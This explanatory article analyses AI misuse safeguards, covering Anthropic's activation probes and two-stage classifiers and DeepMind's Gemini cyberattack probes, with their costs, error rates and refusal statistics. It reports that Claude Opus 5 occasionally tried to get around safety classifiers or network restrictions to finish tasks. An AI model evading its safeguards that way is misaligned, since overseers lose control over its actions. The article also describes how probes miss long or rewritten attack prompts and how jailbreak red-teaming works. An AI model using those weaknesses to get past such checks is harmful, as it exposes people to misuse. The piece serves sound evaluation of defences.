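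Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma models to show how little compute a probe needs. A probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running the separate 4-billion-parameter version. Anthropic's probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic puts the total extra compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The share would be larger for a chatbot that uses less compute, since the classifier needs the same amount whichever model it guards.

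The probe has to judge an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score from the first word. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the positions in the text. They average the probe's raw scores (before σ) over 16 tokens to get *z_t* at each position *t*, and then minimise

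loss = Σ *w_t* × *L*(*y*, σ(*z_t*)), with *w_t* = exp(*z_t*) / Σ exp(*z_s*)

Here *y* is the label of the exchange, *L* is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and the last sum runs over all positions *s*. If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −3 and 2, the weights are 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. Training then depends almost entirely on the third position, so the harmless opening can keep its low score. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on any position to which the probe wrongly gives a high score.

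On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller external classifier and almost as few as the Haiku classifier. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two external classifiers, because their mistakes overlapped less. For messages that reach the second stage, the final system therefore uses both:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

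If the probe gives a raw score of 1 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.8. Applying σ to this gives 31%, compared with 73% for the probe alone. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh the probe's, although the probe's score still affects the result.

The evidence for better protection is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. If the final system had been as easy to break as the oldest one, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. They found one, so the low count could be luck. The comparison is also uneven, because the systems guarded different Claude models and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

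No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage system without a probe either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. One group of testers can therefore miss jailbreaks that a more skilled group would find.

The claimed fall in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the rebuilt older system refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about 32%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to record what it would refuse. It includes any harmful messages the system flagged, so it is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate. It does not measure how many harmful messages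 the system missed.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind puts a prompted broad model in the second stage. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. These requests are hard to detect because attackers and people who defend computers ask similar questions. The table compares some of the probes with prompted Gemini models.

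| Classifier | Weighted error | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long attack prompts missed | Rewritten attack prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 2.64% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 0.3% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 0.7% | 55.4% | 41.8% |
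| Linear probe on average activations | 6.18% | 1.1% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

The weighted error combines results from several test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. A classifier can therefore have a weighted error below 3% and still miss many attacks. The chosen probe's weighted error is close to Flash's, but the probe missed twice as many of the attack prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten. The gap between them would be larger if a company gave missed attacks more weight.

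In Kramár and colleagues' results, the best probes beat Flash-Lite and came close to the two larger models, Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of an LLM's cost. They write that one probe "outperforms all LLMs", but its weighted error was 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro.

The long prompts show how a narrow classifier can fail when its inputs change. All the probes in the table were trained only on short prompts. On long ones, the linear probe missed nearly every attack, because averaging over the whole prompt hides a short dangerous passage. The chosen probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so the length of the rest of the prompt matters much less. Another probe did well after training on long prompts, but training it that way cost 22 times as much.

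In DeepMind's two-stage system, the probe clears messages with low scores, flags those with high scores and passes the uncertain ones to a second model. When that model was Flash, the system had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Its error was lowest when it passed on about 8% of messages. The margins of error are wide, and the researchers drew the cost curve using the test data, which probably makes the best setting look slightly better than it would be in practice.

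If the probe can flag messages outright, fewer messages need a second-stage check, but the broad model can't correct the probe's confident false alarms. In both companies' designs, the broad model also can't correct the probe's confident misses. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### What outsiders can check in late 2026

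Companies still often use broad models without further training when they have little suitable data. Martin and Roger note that developers typically use prompted language models to monitor their own AI agents for dangerous actions, relying on the models' general ability to follow instructions. Classifiers that detect misuse by people are more often fine-tuned on a specific task, perhaps because forbidden subjects are easier to list in advance than dangerous actions.

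The two-stage design seems to have spread to other risks. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5 has a probe that screens all traffic for cybersecurity misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a trained LLM classifier. Anthropic's rules for this model allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, where such searches are more often part of an attack.

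In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays Anthropic's claim that the new classifiers trigger 85% less often, and adds that interruptions on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. These figures show that users meet fewer refusals, but not that the classifiers are more accurate. A classifier with the same accuracy will flag less if the rules now permit a common kind of request. Separating the effect of rule changes from that of better accuracy would require running the old and new classifiers on the same messages and judging both by the new rules.

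Safeguards may also have to withstand the model they guard. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports that, during internal use, the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish the user's task. Anthropic detected such attempts in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, a figure that excludes any attempts its monitoring missed.

Other claims rest on tests that only the company can run. OpenAI says, based on its own retrospective testing, that the safeguards it had in public use would have prevented an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It says it has since strengthened those safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

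Outsiders can measure some false alarms by sending harmless questions to the public service. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* does this for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with academic multiple-choice questions, using Opus 4.8 for comparison. Such a test can show which harmless subjects trigger the classifier, but not how much harm the classifier detects. The result may also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic can adjust the classifier on its servers without releasing a new model.
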